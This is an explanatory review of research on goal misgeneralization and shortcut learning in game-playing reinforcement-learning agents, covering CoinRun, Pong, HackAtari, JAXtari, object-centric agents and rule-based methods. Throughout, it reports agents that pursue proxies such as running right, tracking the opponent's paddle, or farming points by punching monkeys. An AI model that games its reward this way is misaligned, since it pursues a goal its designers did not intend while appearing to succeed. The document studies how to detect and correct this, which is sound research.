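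In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask an expert for its next move when it seemed uncertain. This helped, but asking at random moments worked as well or better. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and so had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. A helper trained on that internal state asked for advice 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% of the time when none was. For a helper trained on the raw image, the figures were 11.4% and 0%. If Trinh and colleagues are right, this favours object lists, which include the coin whether or not its position has mattered so far.

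Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed how training selects its levels. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that level:

*G*(π; θ) = max_π′ *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where *V* is the expected return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the coin is away from the right end in 1 level out of 100. An agent that always runs right then loses at most 0.01 on average, and ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, so it should keep choosing the levels that expose the shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

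They tested the idea in mazes similar to those of Langosco di Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the corner. With ordinary training, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only when it was elsewhere in about 10% of levels, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not always enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. In a harder maze with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The approach also needs a correct reward, so it would not help in *Kangaroo*. Finally, it needs levels that separate the two goals, or a way to create them.

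How early an agent sees corrected levels in training may matter. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target, so retraining an agent on corrected levels might leave some of the old preference in place.

Delfosse's remedy of deleting an object would probably fail in CoinRun, because the shortcut there is "move right", which an agent can follow without referring to any object. A SCoBot's tree could still reveal the problem, since the coin would appear in few or none of its conditions, but there would be no object to delete. Rewarding the agent for approaching the coin would not help unless someone also moved the coin in training, because running right earns that reward too when every coin lies at the right end.

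## How far the argument holds beyond Pong

Delfosse's group has not analyzed other games as closely as Pong. To support the claim that deep agents "consistently" learn shortcuts, it relies mostly on a test that takes less work, in which an agent trained on the normal game plays a modified version that people find no harder.

### Why the test uses easier games

Blüml and colleagues built their 2025 study, which Delfosse co-wrote, on the argument that failing an easier version of a game is stronger evidence that an agent didn't learn the task than failing a harder one. A low score on a harder version may only mean that the agent adapts badly. But an agent that has learned the task should already have the skills an easier version requires, so if it fails there, it probably learned something else that happened to work in training.

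In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a highway, and a collision sends it back. One variation stops all the cars, which makes crossing trivial for anyone who understands the aim. A *Kangaroo* variation removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, and a *Frostbite* variation lines up the floating ice blocks and holds them still. Other changes are barely visible, such as moving the shields in *Space Invaders* one or three pixels to the right.

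By 2025 HackAtari offered more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari has to modify them through the console's memory, which works well for freezing or removing things. But it cannot, for instance, move the ladders in *Kangaroo*, because the game does not keep their positions in memory.

### How people and agents did

The researchers tested the six deep-learning algorithms from the Pong comparison on 17 games (12 for C51), with one to four variations of each game and about 30 variations in all. They also tested several object-centric agents, including SCoBots. They measured the change in performance as

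PC = [(*S*_mod − *R*_mod) − (*S*_orig − *R*_orig)] / |*S*_orig − *R*_orig|,

where *S* is the agent's score and *R* the score of random play, on the modified and the original game. PPO's fall from 18 to −15 in Pong, where random play scores about −21, comes to (6 − 39)/39, or about −85%, if random play does equally badly against the frozen opponent.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 games with one variation each and recruited players online. They report 128 participants in their description of the set-up but 134 in their results, with at least eight per game. Each person practised the normal version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes under evaluation, and then played the variation for another 15.

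People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, and rose drastically on 11. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also gives a larger reward for each robbery, so it is not clearly easier. They fell more on *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. The researchers suspect that players were tired or had learned safe routes that did not carry over. If they had learned such routes, people had also overfitted to the old maze, though their scores fell much less than the deep agents' did.

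The deep agents did far worse on most of the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms lost more. Yet IMPALA's average over the larger set of variations stayed above the expert human reference. Both results can hold because PC compares an agent with its own earlier score, so an agent that starts far above human level can lose half its score and still beat most people.

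SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-centric agents, but most gameplay changes still greatly reduced all of their scores. The paper gives its conclusion in a heading, "The object-centric inductive bias is not enough".

Three features of the design may make the gap between people and agents look larger or more general than it is. Everyone played the variation last, after almost half an hour with the game, so some of the human gains may come from practice. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. And the researchers picked variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to hold steady or improve. This helps find counterexamples, but it makes the 15 games a poor basis for estimating how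 common shortcuts are. The broader set of about 30 variations is better for that, and every algorithm's average dropped there too, though the human experiment did not cover most of it.

### What a lower score can show

The argument from easier games assumes that an agent with the right skills could apply them to the new screen. People can usually do this because they know from everyday life that a parked car is easier to avoid than a moving one. A network trained only on moving cars has not learned this.

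With the cars stopped, two hypothetical *Freeway* agents might both stand still and score nothing, so their scores would not show that they failed for different reasons. One never learned to avoid cars. It memorized the rhythm of the traffic and steps forward when a familiar pattern appears. The other learned to avoid cars, but only moving ones, because it estimates where each car is going from its movement over the last four frames, and the estimate goes wrong when there is no movement.

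In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues at Darmstadt (2026) shifted the contents of the screen horizontally or vertically while keeping the objects' relative positions the same. A pixel-based PPO agent lost 88% of its score. On a set of HackAtari variations, the same type of agent lost only 7%. A pixel agent's score can therefore collapse after a change unrelated to the game's logic, and the agent can look fairly robust on a different selection of altered games. The study trained its agents for 40 million frames, compared with 200 million in the 2025 study, and measured losses differently.

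Delfosse could reply that relying on exact screen positions is itself a shortcut, which is true under the broad definition of the term. But that definition covers both an agent that follows the wrong object and one that follows the right object only in familiar positions, and the second agent's goal is hard to call misaligned.

Better-designed alterations can narrow down the explanation. For example, the frozen-opponent version of Pong removes a single correlation. Researchers can also measure attention alongside scores. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers four algorithms on four Atari games, tracks which objects the agents attend to, and relates differences in attention to how well agents cope with colour changes in *Breakout*. Both methods test a specific cue, but they are less direct than reading a decision tree.

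### The newest tests

*JAXtari*, the 2026 rebuild of Atari games with Delfosse as joint first author, extends the test to more kinds of alteration. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, then tested them on modified versions without further training. Performance fell on most modifications and rose on only a few. In several games, simplifying the game or merely swapping the objects' images was enough to make pixel-based agents fail.

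These results support the earlier finding, but they come from a single algorithm and from agents trained without the 2025 study's random action repeats, which make it harder to succeed by memorizing sequences. The study also involved no human subjects, so in most cases the claim that a modification is easy for people rests on the designers' judgement.

The paper acknowledges that "not every modification defines a meaningful generalization test". Some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy. For example, JAXtari can turn a bonus item into a penalty. An agent that keeps collecting the item is doing what its training rewarded, and a person who had not been told of the change would at first do the same. The paper recommends reporting such reward changes separately from visual changes, simplifications and harder variants.

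JAXtari's speed may matter as much as these first results. A pixel-based agent can finish 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers who suspect a shortcut can alter the game, retrain and compare within a day. They can also vary the game during training, the remedy that worked in CoinRun.

### Are lists of objects the right remedy?

Some of the evidence against a strong version of Delfosse's remedy comes from papers he co-wrote. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept the game's picture but masked out everything except the objects. They trained PPO agents on normal Pong with different inputs, and all reached the maximum score of 21. Against the frozen opponent, the ordinary pixel agent fell to −4.4. A neural agent that received a list of objects scored −21, losing every point. The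 agent with the masked picture scored 20.

This agent could still see the opponent, and nobody had told it which object to ignore. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the result contradicts the SCoBot paper's earlier claim that solving the Pong problem requires extracting symbols. They suggest that a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the image, easily picks up the ball because the ball touches the paddle. This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not test it. With coarser masks, which replace each object with a plain box, average scores were between 8 and 12, and scores varied widely for two of the three types.

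Masking can also create new problems. In *River Raid*, where the player flies along a river and must avoid the banks, agents given masked pictures matched the pixel agent on the normal game. When the researchers changed the river's course, the pixel agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while the masked agents' scores fell from about 8,000 to below 3,000. The masks had hidden the riverbanks, which presumably encouraged the agents to learn the river's normal course from other cues, the kind of shortcut that masking was meant to prevent.

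The same six researchers later studied "object channels", separate maps showing where each type of object is on the screen. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), agents given these maps along with the raw pixels were more robust and learned from fewer samples than agents given pixels alone. The maps add to the network's input, but its reasoning remains as hard to read as before.

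The study by Derstroff and colleagues, which Delfosse did not co-write, suggests why a plain list of objects can do so badly. Such a list normally gives each object's position on the screen. If a cauldron is five pixels to the right of the player in the game *Asterix*, the numbers differ for every place on the screen where this can happen, and the agent has to learn the same response many times. Their alternative subtracts the position of a chosen anchor object, usually the player:

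Δ*p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*_anchor.

If the whole scene moves by *c*, the difference stays the same, because (*p*ᵢ + *c*) − (*p*_anchor + *c*) = *p*ᵢ − *p*_anchor. The agent also uses relative velocities. The team tested both kinds of coordinates in a simple network and in a transformer, a network that can relate any object on the list to any other. They call the transformer with relative coordinates ORBiT. The scores below average the middle half of results on 13 Atari games, scaled so that random play is 0 and the human reference is 1.

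| Input and network | Score | Loss on HackAtari variations | Loss when the scene shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Relative positions, transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

Both networks did worse than the pixel agent when given screen positions, even though their object data came straight from the game's memory. They did better than it when given relative positions, though much of the transformer's larger gain came from a few games, such as *Asterix*. This supports Delfosse's emphasis on relations, since SCoBots also compute distances between objects.

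However, relative positions do not rule out the Pong shortcut. When the player's paddle is the anchor, the opponent's entry contains the vertical distance between the two paddles, which is the quantity the SCoBot misused. And because ORBiT is a neural network, nobody can read a decision tree to see why it chose an action.

A person still has to choose the anchor, which requires judging what matters in the game. In a simple game of tag, ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object.

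### Correcting an agent without making it readable

Logic-based pretraining, by Ye and colleagues including Delfosse, is a different compromise. People write rules for choosing among ready-made skills, such as climbing a ladder. These rules guide the agent early in training, and an ordinary neural network then takes over.

In *Kangaroo*, standard PPO, DQN and C51 agents scored about 14,000 points by punching monkeys but never left the bottom floor in the evaluation. DQN and C51 networks that had trained on games in which the rules chose the actions reached the fourth floor in every run, compared with 30% of runs for the rules alone. PPO reached the fourth floor in 50% of runs, but in that test it was still combined with the rules.

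In one comparison especially relevant to Delfosse's argument, the team gave a PPO agent the object data as well as the pixels but left out the pretraining. It scored 14,247 and never reached the third floor. Having the ladders' positions gives an agent no reason to climb them if punching yields more reward. The rules changed what the agent tried to do, which object data alone could not do.

In *Seaquest*, a game about rescuing divers, the pretrained networks instead scored lower than the standard ones, perhaps because the rules or skills were poorly chosen. The *Kangaroo* agents now climb, but people cannot inspect why. If one of them had learned a new shortcut, finding it would again require testing the agent in altered games or analyzing its network.

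### Readable rules with the wrong meaning

Agents that keep their rules have a different weakness, because someone has to define the terms in those rules. In a rule such as "go right if you are left of a ladder", "left of" is usually a function that someone wrote by hand for that game. In *Kangaroo*, "left of" should apply only to ladders on the player's floor, whereas in *Seaquest* height does not matter.

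In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), again including Delfosse, let the agent learn these functions. A language model first writes a generic version of each relation as code, which turns the offset between two objects into a truth value between 0 and 1. The agent then trains its own version to earn reward, with a penalty for differing from the generic one. The penalty can shrink during training so that the agent gradually relies more on experience.

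In a simplified *Kangaroo* without enemies, agents with learned relations averaged up to 3,625 points, close to the 3,683 for agents with expert-written relations. Agents that used the language model's relations unchanged scored no more than 1,112. In the full game, the best-scoring agent with learned relations averaged 8,155 points but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert-written relations. In *Seaquest*, by contrast, the agent with expert-written relations scored highest but never rescued all the divers, while one agent with learned relations did so about once per episode.

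Shindo and colleagues also found relations that no longer matched their names. "Left of ladder" sometimes responded to a ladder on another floor, and "on ladder" favoured the top floor even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top brought such a large reward. Someone reading the rules would see a sensible condition and assume it had its ordinary meaning, which is much the same mistake people can make with importance maps. The researchers noticed the errors by mapping where each relation holds, which was possible because the relations are simple. Checking such an agent therefore means checking what its relations respond to as well as reading its rules.

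### Repairing rules outside Atari

Kintsugi, which Delfosse also co-wrote, applies the idea of readable and correctable policies outside video games. Cao and colleagues tested it on household tasks described in text, online shopping, crafting tasks and simulated robot arms. A language model proposes corrections to the policy, but the finished policy runs without it.

In ALFWorld, the household benchmark, the system began with no task rules and a success rate of 0%. Three rounds of editing added 13 rules and raised the success rate to 100%. The first round fixed picking up and placing objects, the second fixed using a light, and the third fixed cleaning, heating and cooling. No round broke tasks that already worked. For example, one repair adds a rule to open a closed cabinet before trying to put something into it. People can read that rule, trace later actions to it, and remove it if it causes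 trouble.

The 100% result needs some caution because the tasks listed in the repair record add up to 134, the same number as in the final evaluation. If they are the same tasks, the result is better evidence of how well the system can repair known failures than of how it would handle new ones. On RoboSuite, the system completed 68 of 75 attempts using object positions supplied by the robot-arm simulator.

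These repairs also address a different kind of error from the one in Pong. The household agent failed visibly because it lacked a rule. A shortcut is dangerous because the agent succeeds in training. Kintsugi accepts an edit if success improves and protected cases do not get worse, so a rule equivalent to "follow the opponent's paddle" would pass in normal Pong. Someone would still have to read the rule and reject it, or include a test in which it fails.

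Kintsugi also provides limited evidence about language-model agents. Cao and colleagues let a language model choose the actions in ALFWorld, with and without access to the finished rules. It succeeded in 39.5% of tasks without the rules, 50% with the rules in its prompt, and 97.8% when it could consult them through software tools. Readable task knowledge can therefore help a language model act correctly. The experiment did not examine the model's own reasons for its choices or check them for shortcuts.
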